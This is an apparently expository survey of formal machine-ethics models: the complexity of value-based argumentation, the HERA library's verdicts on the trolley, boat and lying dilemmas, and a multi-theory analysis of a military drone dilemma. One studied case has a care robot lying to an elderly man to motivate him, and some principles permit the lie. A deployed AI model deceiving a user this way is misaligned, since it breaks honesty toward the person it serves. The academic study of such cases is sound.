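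When life ranks first, the arguments for cameras and for education attack each other. Both appeal to life, so no ranking of values can break the cycle. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would lean towards education, because it saves lives without the loss of privacy. That is a sensible way to break the tie, but it is not part of the labelling rules.

A politician who already favours cameras can use the list to find the ranking that supports them, which puts money above lives and lives above privacy. Someone who rejects that ranking can still support cameras by putting life first, but then needs another reason to prefer cameras to education.

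### How long the search can take

With *k* values there are *k*! strict rankings, where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Ten values give 3,628,800 rankings. Kim and colleagues call checking that many impractical, although a computer that labels a million small graphs per second would finish in less than four seconds. At that speed, 15 values would take about two weeks and 20 values about 77,000 years.

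A cleverer method might avoid trying every ranking, but there is strong reason to doubt that any method is fast in all cases. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" that quickly. Subjective acceptance belongs to NP because the evidence is a ranking, which the labelling procedure can check. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for it would provide fast algorithms for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

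Dunne and Bench-Capon showed in 2004 that subjective acceptance is NP-complete and objective acceptance is co-NP-complete. In co-NP problems, a computer can quickly check evidence for a "no" answer, rather than for a "yes" as in NP. A single ranking that rejects the argument proves that it is not objectively accepted. Showing that no such ranking exists is generally much harder.

These results concern the worst cases as the number of values grows. Bench-Capon argues that they matter little in practice because many disputes involve only two values and therefore two rankings. That is fair for Hal and Carla, but a modeller can change the verdict by using fewer values, as the split between the two lives showed. Keeping the list short to make the search easier may therefore remove a morally important distinction.

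The search also becomes easier if the searcher specifies every argument that the audience should accept. Dunne and Bench-Capon describe an algorithm that looks for a ranking under which the audience accepts exactly a given set of arguments. In the city example, this set could be *a*, *d*, *e*, *f*. Since *a* attacks *d* and *e*, and the audience must accept all three, economics and traffic must both rank above sustainability. The audience must also reject *c*, which only *f* can defeat, so traffic must rank above economics, which leaves T > E > S as the only possible ranking.

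As printed, the algorithm checks that *f* could defeat *c* but doesn't record that traffic must therefore outrank economics. It could return E > T > S, which accepts *b* and *c* instead of *a* and *d*. We can repair this by filling in the ranking from the top and adding a value only if it and the values above it meet all of its conditions. The repaired search is still fast, so a person who states a complete position can quickly find out whether any ranking supports it. The problem is hard when the person states only a single conclusion, because the searcher must also work out which other arguments should accompany it.

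### Easier cases and satisfiability solvers

Paul Dunne conjectured that the search for a ranking that accepts a single conclusion is tractable whenever at most two arguments share a value. Kim and colleagues disproved this by translating a standard NP-complete logic problem into such graphs. The search remains hard even if only one attack in the graph is between arguments with the same value. It becomes tractable if at most two arguments share a value and the arguments divide into two groups with no attacks inside either group. With three arguments per value, it can be hard even when the attacks form a tree, meaning a graph without loops.

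Kim and colleagues also found a tractable class that limits the number of arguments per value only indirectly. They draw a line between two arguments if one attacks the other or if they share a value. The treewidth of the resulting graph measures how far it is from being a tree. A tree with at least one line has treewidth 1, and the city example has treewidth 2. If the treewidth stays below a fixed limit, the search time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. The proof relies on a general theorem about such graphs, and Kim and colleagues say the resulting algorithm leaves much room for improvement.

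The search for a ranking can also be done by a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a way to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the formula is true. Dunne's *Propositional Encodings of Value-based Argumentation Questions* translates the search into such a formula. Each argument has a variable for whether the audience accepts it, and each ordered pair of values has a variable for whether the first ranks above the second. The formula requires a consistent ranking, no successful attacks between accepted arguments, and a defence against every successful attack from outside. The searcher adds the requirement that the audience accept the desired conclusion, and any solution contains a ranking under which it does.

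Representing a ranking of 20 values takes only 400 variables, while listing every possible ranking would mean listing about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. The number of conditions grows with the cube of the number of values, which Dunne acknowledges could be an obstacle. Solvers often work well on large formulas, but the worst cases remain hard.

The same translation can test objective acceptance. For each argument *x*, Dunne adds a copy *x*′ that has the same value and that only *x* attacks. A ranking accepts *x*′ exactly when it rejects *x*, so if the solver finds no ranking that accepts *x*′, every ranking accepts *x*.

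### The cost of the forward problem

In value-based argumentation, computing the verdict from a given ranking of values is quick, but finding a ranking that produces a chosen verdict can be slow. Stenseke (2023) argues in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* that even the forward problem of working out what an ethical theory requires is usually intractable for a machine. Stenseke found difficulties in problems based on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, especially when the machine has to satisfy the theory perfectly.

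Stenseke introduces the problem with a salad bar. Some ingredients taste good alone but terrible together, so a customer who wants the best possible salad may have to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients give 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which would take about 34 years to consider at one per second. A consequentialist machine faces a similar problem if the value of each action depends on which other actions accompany it. He also identifies predicting effects, acting with incomplete information, and learning from experience as sources of difficulty.

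He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but accepts that a machine may have to make decisions that are only good enough given the time and knowledge it has. His result is compatible with the speed of the labelling procedure because the two start from different inputs. Before the graph for Hal and Carla can be labelled, somebody has to think of the danger to Carla, find out how much insulin she has, and decide which arguments attack which.

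## HERA: several ethical principles applied to one causal model

The Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent (HERA) applies different ethical principles to a fixed causal model of the situation, much as a search over audiences applies different rankings of values to a fixed set of arguments. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) present HERA as a software library and demonstrate it on IMMANUEL, a robot that gives a verdict on a dilemma and explains it. They include several principles because an action that passes more than one may be acceptable to more people, a robot whose principles disagree can hesitate and ask a human, and designers can give robots different moral personalities.

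### The causal model

Lindner and colleagues call their format a causal agency model. It contains:

- actions, exactly one of which the agent performs in each option
- consequences, each of which is either true or false
- structural equations, which determine each consequence from the actions and the other consequences, without going round in a circle
- utilities, whole numbers for how good or bad each action and consequence is
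- intentions, a list of what the agent aims at in performing each action

In the equations, := means "is true exactly when", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The trolley model has two equations:

- *one dies* := *switch*
- *five die* := ¬*switch*

One death has a utility of −1 and five deaths have a utility of −5, while the survival of the one has a utility of 1 and the survival of the five has a utility of 5. A bystander who throws the switch intends ¬*five die*, meaning that the five do not die. Refraining is also an action, but it does not appear in any equation, so in this model it can allow harm but not cause it.

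HERA uses a but-for test to identify causes. One fact *x* is a but-for cause of another fact *y*, written *x* ⇝ *y*, if both are true and setting *x* to false would make *y* false. Throwing the switch is a but-for cause of the one death and of the survival of the five.

### Three principles in symbols

Write *u* for utility and cons(*w*) for everything that is true of the consequences in option *w*, including the deaths that do not happen. The utilitarian principle permits *w* if no other option has a higher total:

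- *u*(cons(*w*)) ≥ *u*(cons(*v*)) for every option *v*

The Pareto principle, which borrows an idea from economics, never adds harms and benefits together. Let good(*w*) and bad(*w*) be the sets of good and bad consequences of *w*. Option *v* dominates *w* if:

- good(*w*) ⊆ good(*v*), so *v* has every good consequence that *w* has
- bad(*v*) ⊆ bad(*w*), so *v* has no bad consequence that *w* lacks
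- at least one of these pairs of sets differs, so *v* is better in some respect

The principle permits every option that no other option dominates.

The principle of double effect permits an action *a* that meets five conditions. Here *c* and *d* stand for consequences that *a* causes, and I*c* means that the agent intends *c*.

1. *u*(*a*) ≥ 0. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. If I*c*, then *u*(*c*) ≥ 0. The agent intends nothing bad.
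3. For some *c*, I*c* and *u*(*c*) > 0. The agent intends something good.
4. There are no *c* and *d* such that *c* ⇝ *d*, *u*(*c*) < 0 and *u*(*d*) > 0. Nothing bad is a means to something good.
5. The utilities of all the consequences that *a* causes add up to more than 0. The good outweighs the bad.

The published definition of a caused consequence covers only things that happen. The verdicts below follow only if it also covers things the action prevents, because otherwise saving the five workers would not count in favour of throwing the switch.

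### The switch, the boat and the lie

In the boat dilemma, an overloaded boat is about to sink with four people on board. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, he drowns and the other three live. The equations are:

- *sinks* := ¬*throw*
- *big dies* := *throw* ∨ *sinks*
- *three die* := *sinks*

The biggest person's death has a utility of −1 and the deaths of the three have −3, while their survival has 1 and 3 respectively. The crew intend ¬*three die*. Under the second equation, the biggest person dies whatever the crew do.

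In the lying dilemma, a care robot tries to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise and eat healthily. It tells him, falsely, that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The lie causes a false belief, the belief motivates him, and he exercises and becomes healthy. The robot intends only his health. The false belief has a utility of −1, good health 5 and poor health −5.

Acting has the higher total utility each time: 4 against −4 for the switch, 2 against −4 on the boat, and 4 against −5 for the lie. Lindner and colleagues report these verdicts:

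| Principle | Throw switch | Refrain | Throw man overboard | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Double effect | permitted | not applicable | permitted | not applicable | forbidden | not applicable |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

The Pareto principle permits the bystander to act or refrain, because each choice leads to the death of someone who would survive under the other. On the boat, throwing the man overboard dominates refraining, because he dies either way and the other three die only if he is not thrown.

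Double effect forbids the lie under condition 4, because the false belief is bad and Mr Smith's health depends on that belief. If the modeller instead gave the act of lying a utility of −1 and left the belief neutral, the lie would break condition 1. By the published definitions, this second encoding would also change a verdict under the Pareto principle, which ignores the value of acts. Lying would then have no bad consequences and would dominate honesty.

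The entries for refraining under double effect are unclear. The table lists them as "not applicable" because refraining has no effects to assess, but the paper's text describes refraining as permissible in the trolley and lying cases. Taken literally, the five conditions would forbid it. Condition 3 requires the agent to intend a good consequence of what it does, which is impossible if it causes nothing, and condition 5 fails because the total is 0.

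### Who forbids throwing the man overboard?

A designer can use the table to find a principle that gives a chosen verdict. Double effect is the only principle in the table that forbids the lie. A designer who thinks that throwing the switch is optional but that the crew must throw the man overboard needs the Pareto principle. No principle in the table forbids throwing him overboard, so anyone who wants that verdict has to change the model. The new calculations below test some ways of doing so.

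Assigning his death a lower utility doesn't change any of the verdicts. If its utility is *x*, throwing him scores *x* + 3 and refraining scores *x* − 3, so the utilitarian principle favors throwing him by 6 for every *x*. The Pareto comparison is also unchanged as long as his death is bad. The principle of double effect doesn't count his death, because throwing him is not a but-for cause of it. If the crew had done nothing, he would have drowned with the ship.

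This last point looks like a defect in the test of causation. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, call such cases overdetermination. In one of their examples, a loudspeaker factory discharges enough waste to leave a village without drinking water, and a few hours later a medicine factory discharges enough to have done the same. The first factory caused the shortage, although the village would have lost its water anyway. Sarmiento and colleagues use a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the result. They translated this test into a logic program and proved that the program finds exactly the causes that meet their definition.

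Joseph Halpern's definition of an actual cause deals with the boat in a similar way. Lindner and colleagues mention it in a footnote but consider it unnecessary for their purposes. As *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) restates it, *x* can be an actual cause of *y* if *y* would have failed without *x* while some other facts stayed as they actually were. Suppose the crew throw the man, so the ship stays afloat. Hold that fact in place and take away the throw:

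- *big dies* := false ∨ false

He survives in that case, so throwing him is an actual cause of his death. Double effect still permits it. The crew do not intend his death, and the total in condition 5 is now −1 + 3 = 2. Condition 4 holds because, in the equations, the other three live as a result of the lost weight. Setting *big dies* to false leaves the ship afloat and the three alive, whichever definition of causation we use. Under the richer definition, however, the value of his death matters. If it were −3 or lower, condition 5 would fail and double effect would forbid throwing him.

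A more direct change is to give the act of throwing a person overboard a utility of −1. The act then violates condition 1, so double effect forbids it while still permitting the switch. The utilitarian and Pareto verdicts don't change, since both principles depend only on consequences. The change gives the desired verdict because the modeller has built it into the model. Condition 1 forbids acts that are bad in themselves, but the model contains no reason for thinking that this act is bad.

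Scoring survival as 0 instead of as a benefit also produces "forbidden", perhaps by accident. The crew's aim of saving three lives then has no positive utility, so condition 3 fails. But it also fails for the bystander's aim of saving five, so double effect would forbid the switch too. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) say in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* that their findings do not depend on whether survival scores 0 or more. That is correct for the utilitarian and Pareto principles, the only ones they use.

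Other definitions of a means do not help either. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) treats a harm as a side effect if the good result would still come about without the people and things involved in the harm. Without the biggest person, the boat would no longer be overloaded, so his death is a side effect. The death of Foot's caver, who is stuck in the mouth of the cave, is also a side effect, because his companions could walk out if he were not there. The large man on the footbridge is a means, because without him the trolley would kill the five.

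Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also require the net benefit to exceed a threshold, not just 0. If we set the threshold at 3 in the HERA models, the switch passes with a total of 4 and throwing the man fails with a total of 3. But this is a poor reason to treat the cases differently, because two more passengers would reverse the verdict on throwing the man.

### From single actions to plans

Robots usually carry out sequences of actions, and a step that looks bad by itself may be necessary for a good result. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore applies HERA's principles to whole plans. To test whether a harm is a means, the method deletes the harmful effect from one or more actions and runs the plan again. If some deletion prevents the agent from reaching a goal, the harm was a means to it. The method has to try combinations of deletions because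 one effect can make up for the loss of another. If a plan turns on a lamp and lights a candle, the room stays bright when either light is removed, so both must be removed to show that the light was needed.

They test the plans on the switch and footbridge dilemmas. The principle of double effect permits throwing the switch. It forbids pushing the man off the bridge, both because they assigned pushing a utility of −1 and because his death is a means of saving the others.

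The second reason depends on the model encoding the man's position and his death as a single fact, "dead on track". If the program deletes that fact, he is still on the bridge and the tram kills the five. If the modeller had recorded the two separately, the program could delete his death and leave him on the track, where he would still stop the tram. The program would then not count his death as a means, and would forbid the plan only because of the −1 for pushing. This is the question Foot raised about how close two events must be to count as one.

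The same shortcut can also be used to forbid throwing the man off the boat. One variable stands for "thrown into the sea and drowned", with a utility of −1, and the ship stays afloat when that variable is true. His drowning is now a but-for cause of the others' survival, which violates condition 4. This also changes the verdict of the Pareto principle. Drowning in the sea and drowning with the ship are now different harms, so throwing him overboard no longer dominates refraining, and the principle permits the crew to do either.

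The 2019 paper adds two principles that forbid avoidable harm. The do-no-harm principle forbids a plan that results in a harm if leaving out some of the plan's actions would have avoided that harm. It forbids both throwing the switch and pushing the man off the bridge. The Asimovian principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, forbids a plan that results in a harm if any other plan would have avoided that harm. It forbids every plan in both trolley cases. If we apply them to the original boat, however, both principles permit throwing the man overboard, because no plan saves him. The Asimovian principle even requires it, since refraining leads to three avoidable deaths.

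*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), by Lindner and Bentzen, extends HERA to cover Kant's rule against using anyone merely as a means. Its models also record which people an action affects and which people the agent treats as ends, so that a formula can check whether the action follows the rule.

Moving to plans also changes condition 5 of double effect. The 2017 version counts only the consequences the action causes. The 2019 version adds up everything in the final state, including events the agent could not influence. Suppose ten people die elsewhere whatever the bystander does, and the modeller includes their deaths at −10. The final state after throwing the switch then totals −1 + 5 − 10 = −6, so double effect forbids the rescue.

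Checking a plan can take much longer than checking one action. For a rule that depends only on whether each act is bad in itself, the time grows in proportion to the length of the plan. For do-no-harm and double effect, the problem is co-NP-complete, like objective acceptance in value-based argumentation. For the utilitarian and Asimovian principles it is PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Most researchers think this class contains harder problems than co-NP. The utilitarian check is so demanding because it must cover every state the agent could have reached, while the double-effect check covers only parts of the plan itself.

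### When the robot is unsure what is good

A person must write the causal model before HERA can judge anything, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises the concern that the agent cannot revise this model in new circumstances. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and take a first step toward addressing it by letting the robot learn utilities. They use Stuart Armstrong's "cake or death" problem, in which a robot is uncertain whether it should bake people a cake or kill three of them.

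The robot starts with four models, one for each combination of cakes and deaths being good or bad, and gives each a probability of 0.25. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and that they condemn things with the reverse probabilities. It then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death. Bayes' rule raises the probability of "cakes good, deaths bad" to 0.64. Adding up the models in which each principle permits an action gives the robot's belief that the action is permissible:

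| Principle | Baking: at first | After praise | After both | Killing: at first | After praise | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Double effect | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pareto | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The praise doesn't help the utilitarian robot choose, because in these models the value of killing always decides which action is better. The Pareto robot still gives killing a probability of 0.36. If cakes and deaths are both bad, baking causes a harm that killing does not, so baking cannot dominate killing, however small that harm is. The probabilities are about what is good. The robot applies each ethical principle separately and doesn't assign a probability to any principle being correct.

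*Felix Lindner Publications*, Lindner's own list of his papers, summarises a 2018 pilot study with Hanna Stellmach in which 80 people watched a video of a robot explaining a moral dilemma and its decision. Participants who did not already know the dilemma tended to blame the robot more for the same action if it expressed uncertainty.

### Does the causal structure make a dilemma hard?

Kuhnert and colleagues used disagreement between the utilitarian and Pareto principles to predict which dilemmas people find difficult. In what they call Type 1 dilemmas, such as the trolley, acting harms people who would otherwise be safe, and the principles disagree about whether one may refrain. In Type 2 dilemmas, such as the boat, acting harms only people who would be harmed anyway, and the principles agree that one must act. Kuhnert and colleagues expected Type 2 dilemmas to seem easier.

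Sixty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw three pairs of dilemmas. They chose the harder decision in each pair, assuming that they should aim to save lives. The third dilemma was a Type 1 case in which doctors can save a pregnant woman or her triplets.

| Pair | Chose the first as harder | Chose the second as harder |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy, trolley | 30 | 30 |
| Pregnancy, boat | 38 | 22 |
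| Trolley, boat | 44 | 16 |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports the middle result as significant at the 5 per cent level, but recomputing the exact two-sided test gives a probability of about 5.2 per cent. The probability for the last result is well below 0.1 per cent. Participants' average difficulty ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not differ significantly. The boat was also the only Type 2 dilemma in these comparisons, so some other feature of the story could explain why it seemed easier. Kuhnert and colleagues call for a replication with more participants and better-balanced materials.

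### Inferring the principle from what a robot does

A robot's actions reveal less about its ethical principle than the table of verdicts does, because an action shows that the robot counted the chosen option as permitted, but not whether it also permitted the other. A robot that throws the switch could be following any of the three principles. If it also refuses to lie to Mr Smith, it could be following double effect or the Pareto principle, but not utilitarianism. If it does lie, only double effect is ruled out. Refusing to throw the man overboard would be the most informative choice, since only double effect could allow it, and then only if refraining counts as permitted.

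Explanations can narrow down which principle a robot is using. Lindner and Möllney (2019), in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, gave HERA a way to extract the reasons for a verdict from the principle's logical formula. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) reports a test of whether explanations help people work out a robot's principle, and the results indicate that they did. Some of the explanations were contrastive, comparing the robot's plan with an alternative the user had suggested. The results do not show that people can recover a principle from behaviour alone, because the participants had the robot's reasons as well as its choice.

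## The drone dilemma: three theories and the assumptions that decide between them

HERA adds up numerical utilities, so it needs a common scale for everything at stake. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) apply several theories to a case without such a scale. They think human lives and military equipment are hard to compare even when each has a number, so their model compares facts in pairs.

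The three researchers, from the French aerospace research centre ONERA, illustrate the model with a dilemma of their own. In a war, an allied drone is flying to destroy an automated missile launcher that threatens a strategic ammunition factory. Before it arrives, a missile heads for a supply shed close to civilians. In the first option, called shielding below, the drone flies into the missile's path. This protects the civilians, but the missile destroys the drone, and the launcher can then attack the factory. In the second, called attacking, the drone carries on and destroys the launcher, but the missile hits the shed and harms the civilians.

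### Four facts in two fields

A fact in this model is a variable with two opposed values, such as "safe" and "harmed". Each fact belongs to a field, a group of things of the same kind. Bonnemains and colleagues use four facts and two fields, and count each outcome as positive (+) or negative (−):

| Fact | Field | If the drone shields | If the drone attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | human lives | safe (+) | harmed (−) |
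| Drone | goods | destroyed (−) | undamaged (+) |
| Goal of destroying the launcher | goods | not reached (−) | reached (+) |
| Factory | goods | threatened (−) | undamaged (+) |

The model does not record how many civilians are in danger or how badly the missile would hurt them.

Utilitarianism uses a preference relation between facts. The designer can state preferences one pair at a time or rank the fields. If human lives rank above goods, any benefit to people is preferable to any benefit in goods, and any loss of goods is preferable to any harm to people. No quantity of goods can then outweigh a harm to a person, as with the layers in MARS.

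The doctrine of double effect uses a separate relation, proportionality. One fact is proportional to another if it is less important than the other or about as important. In an example from Bonnemains and colleagues, hitting an attacker who is trying to kill you is proportional, but trying to kill someone who has hit you is not.

### From single facts to sets

Each decision has several effects, so the designer also needs a rule for extending a relation from single facts to sets of facts. Let *R* be either relation, and let *F* and *G* be two sets. Bonnemains and colleagues offer two rules:

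- **EachForOne:** *F R G* if for every *f* in *F* there is some *g* in *G* such that *f R g*.
- **OneForEach:** *F R G* if for every *g* in *G* there is some *f* in *F* such that *f R g*.

In a test of whether harms are proportional to benefits, *F* contains the harms and *G* the benefits. EachForOne requires every harm to have a benefit important enough to match it. OneForEach requires every benefit to have a harm minor enough to match it.

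Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* (2016), illustrate the difference with Sam, who is thinking of stealing a candy. He would feel guilty and be punished, and he considers the guilt, but not the punishment, proportional to having the candy. EachForOne fails because no benefit is proportional to the punishment. OneForEach holds because the candy is the only benefit and the guilt is proportional to it, so the punishment makes no difference. The paper calls these rules "democratic" and "elitist".

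Neither rule adds up harms or benefits, so under EachForOne, one important benefit can justify any number of harms, provided that each harm, taken alone, is proportional to that benefit.

### Deriving the verdicts

The utilitarian theory permits one decision and forbids the other if both its benefits and its harms are preferable to the other's. If neither decision's benefits are preferable, or neither's harms are, the theory leaves both decisions undetermined. This happens in the drone case until the designer specifies how lives compare with goods. Once lives rank above goods, the civilians' safety is preferable to each of the three benefits of attacking, and each of the three losses from shielding is preferable to harming the civilians. Both comparisons then favour shielding under either rule for comparing sets.

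Under the deontological theory, whether a decision is permitted depends only on its nature. The designer labels each decision good, neutral or bad, and the theory permits everything that is not bad. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that both decisions are good, so the theory permits both.

Their version of double effect has three rules, against HERA's five conditions. It leaves out intention, on the assumption that the agent never wants a harm to happen. A decision must satisfy all three:

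1. The decision is good or neutral.
2. No harm is a means to a benefit.
3. The set of harms is proportional to the set of benefits.

Shielding satisfies the first rule, and it satisfies the third under both set rules because Bonnemains and colleagues assume that each of the three losses is proportional to the civilians' safety. But it breaks the second rule because they treat the drone's destruction as the means of saving the civilians.

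Attacking satisfies the first two rules, since harming the civilians does not help to destroy the launcher. Whether it satisfies the third depends on the set rule. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the harm to the civilians is proportional to keeping the factory undamaged, which is enough for EachForOne. OneForEach also requires a harm proportional to the drone's survival. Attacking fails this test because the only harm is to the civilians, and it is too serious.

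| Decision | Utilitarian, fields not ranked | Utilitarian, lives above goods | Deontological | Double effect, EachForOne | Double effect, OneForEach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | undetermined | permitted | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Attack | undetermined | forbidden | permitted | permitted | forbidden |

The utilitarian verdict depends on treating any harm to people as worse than any loss of goods, while double effect depends on treating harm to the civilians as no more important than the factory, or only slightly more. The formalism allows both assumptions because preference and proportionality are separate relations, but the two theories disagree partly because the designer values the factory differently in each.

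### Settings that leave only shielding

Suppose a designer wants the drone to shield the civilians and looks for settings that permit this and forbid the attack. The results below are new calculations from the published definitions, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Theory | Settings that permit only shielding |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The civilians' safety is preferable to each of the three goods |
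| Deontological | Shielding is good or neutral, and attacking is bad |
| Double effect | The drone's destruction is not a harm, or is not a means, and attacking breaks at least one rule |

Here the utilitarian condition is paired with the assumption that preferences about losses mirror preferences about benefits, so that if the civilians' safety is preferable to the factory's, threatening the factory is preferable to harming the civilians. Shielding then wins only if the civilians matter more than each of the drone, the goal and the factory, and attacking wins only if each of those three matters more than the civilians. If the designer puts the civilians above the drone but below the factory, the theory leaves both decisions undetermined under either set rule.

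For double effect, the simplest change is to make the drone's destruction neutral. The definitions allow this because a fact need not be positive or negative. The rules then apply to shielding as follows:

1. The decision is still good.
2. The remaining harms are the missed goal and the threatened factory. Neither is a means of saving the civilians.
3. Both harms are proportional to the civilians' safety, so EachForOne holds. The civilians' safety is the only benefit, and the missed goal is proportional to it, so OneForEach holds too.

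Double effect therefore permits shielding under both set rules. It still forbids attacking under OneForEach, because nobody has assumed that harm to the civilians is proportional to reaching the goal. Under EachForOne, it permits both decisions unless the designer also labels attacking bad or denies that harm to the civilians is proportional to the factory's safety.

If the designer counts the destruction as a benefit, perhaps because the enemy might otherwise capture the drone, OneForEach needs the extra assumption that some harm is proportional to the destruction as well.

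There is a good case for the neutral setting. Bonnemains and colleagues observe that double effect forbids self-sacrifice, and ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger. The harm in Foot's examples is an injury to a person, and a modeller can reasonably deny that losing a machine is the same kind of harm. A designer could still count the loss of the drone under utilitarianism.

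But the neutral setting would not help if the aircraft had a human pilot, since nobody would call the pilot's death neutral. The designer would instead have to question the claim that the destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues express this claim as a temporal logic formula under which the drone's destruction leads to the civilians' safety in every possible future. Taken literally, this is false, because the civilians would still be in danger if the drone crashed into a hill on the way.

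The drone protects them by being in the missile's path, and it would protect them equally well if it were strong enough to survive the impact. If the model records the impact and the destruction as separate facts, and only the impact as the means, double effect permits shielding even though the destruction remains a harm. Whether the two can be separated this way is the question Foot raised about the cave explorers, and the formalism does not settle it.

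A designer who already ranks lives above goods needs to make two more changes for all three theories to permit only shielding. The designer needs to label attacking bad, so that both deontology and double effect forbid it, and either make the drone's destruction neutral or deny that it is the means.

### Where the designer's judgment enters

Bonnemains and colleagues list the places where their own judgment affects the result. Each one corresponds to a step in the derivation:

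| The designer's choice | The step in the drone case | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts to include | The four facts | Adding the shed can leave the utilitarian verdict undetermined |
| What is positive or negative | The drone's destruction is negative | If it is neutral, double effect permits shielding |
| Which decisions are good or bad | Both are good | If attacking is bad, deontology and double effect forbid it |
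| Which facts or fields to prefer | Lives rank above goods | If goods rank above lives, utilitarianism permits only attacking |
| What is proportional | Harm to civilians is proportional to the factory's safety | Without this, double effect forbids attacking under both set rules |
| How to compare sets | EachForOne or OneForEach | Double effect permits or forbids attacking |

They explain why each choice is open to dispute. People choose and calibrate the sensors that supply the facts, and no list of facts can be complete. They contrast reporting a criminal with reporting someone in 1945 to show that the nature of a decision can depend on its context. A ranking of fields ignores the size of a harm or loss. They also concede that a military setting might change what counts as positive or negative.

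The first row of the table comes from another new calculation, which adds a fact for the story's supply shed. The missile destroys the shed if the drone attacks, but the published model leaves it out. Bonnemains and colleagues say they include only facts whose values change as a result of the agent's decision, and the shed meets that test. Adding it gives shielding a second benefit and attacking a second harm, which should strengthen the case for shielding.

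The utilitarian verdict becomes undetermined. Under EachForOne, each benefit of shielding must be preferable to some benefit of attacking. The civilians' safety meets this condition, but the ranking of fields does not determine whether an intact shed is preferable to an intact drone, factory or mission, since all of these are goods. Under OneForEach, the benefits pass but the harms fail, because the ranking again does not establish that any loss from shielding is preferable to losing the shed. The designer can restore the verdict by assuming that the shed matters more than the drone.

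Adding the shed has a stranger result for double effect under OneForEach. The theory originally forbade attacking because the harm to the civilians was too serious to be proportional to the drone's survival. If the designer assumes that losing the shed is proportional both to the drone's survival and to reaching the goal, each benefit of attacking now has a proportional harm, and the theory permits the attack. Since the only change is that the model counts more damage, this is a strong reason not to use OneForEach to test proportionality.

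The choice of facts can also determine whether the machine detects a dilemma. ETHICAA's *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), the white paper of a French research project that included Bonnemains and Tessier, defines a dilemma as a situation in which every available decision is bad in itself or has at least one negative consequence. If the designer left the drone, the goal and the factory out of the facts, shielding would be a good decision with no negative consequences, so the drone would not be in a dilemma by this definition.

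Bonnemains and colleagues mention causality in passing, but their inventory omits one assumption, that the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Double effect forbids shielding because of this assumption combined with the negative label on the destruction.

### Do more theories help?

Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that one theory is not enough to compute an ethical decision, and that a machine should consider several to get the widest possible view. Their examples support the first claim. In the drone case, deontology permits both decisions, and utilitarianism cannot compare them until somebody ranks the fields. In their model of the footbridge case, a machine that used only double effect would have no permitted option. Double effect forbids pushing the man because his death is a means, and it forbids doing nothing because five deaths are not proportional to one life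 saved.

The objection is that every added theory brings new choices for the designer. Utilitarianism needs a preference relation, deontology needs labels, and double effect needs judgments about proportionality and causes. Deontology and the first rule of double effect also use the same labels, so a mistake in one label can affect two of the three verdicts.

If the machine has to act, the designer must also choose how to combine the theories. Bonnemains and colleagues suggest voting systems as one possibility for future work. With lives ranked above goods, a simple vote on the table of verdicts gives the following results:

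- If a decision needs the approval of all three theories, the drone may do neither.
- If it needs the approval of one, the drone may do either.
- If it needs a majority, the drone may do either under EachForOne, with two approvals each, but may only shield under OneForEach, with two approvals against one.

The majority verdict therefore depends on the rule that just one of the theories uses to compare sets. Weighting the theories would not solve the problem. ETHICAA warns against assigning them weights such as 0.6 and 0.2. It accepts numbers for countable things, such as victims or money, but if a weight has no objective basis, the only justification for the chosen decision is that it got the highest score.

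The objection has much less force if the machine reports the verdicts to a person instead of combining them. The disagreement over shielding then leads the person to ask whether the loss of the drone is a harm that the plan uses as a means, a question that does not arise under utilitarianism alone. Bonnemains and colleagues make a similarly limited claim for formal models in general. They say that formalisation helps to identify and locate subjectivity but does not remove it. In the drone case, this is true of the entries in the model, since anyone can change one and see which verdicts follow. It is less true of what the designer leaves out, since nothing in the published derivation points to the missing shed and a reader has to go back to the story to notice it.

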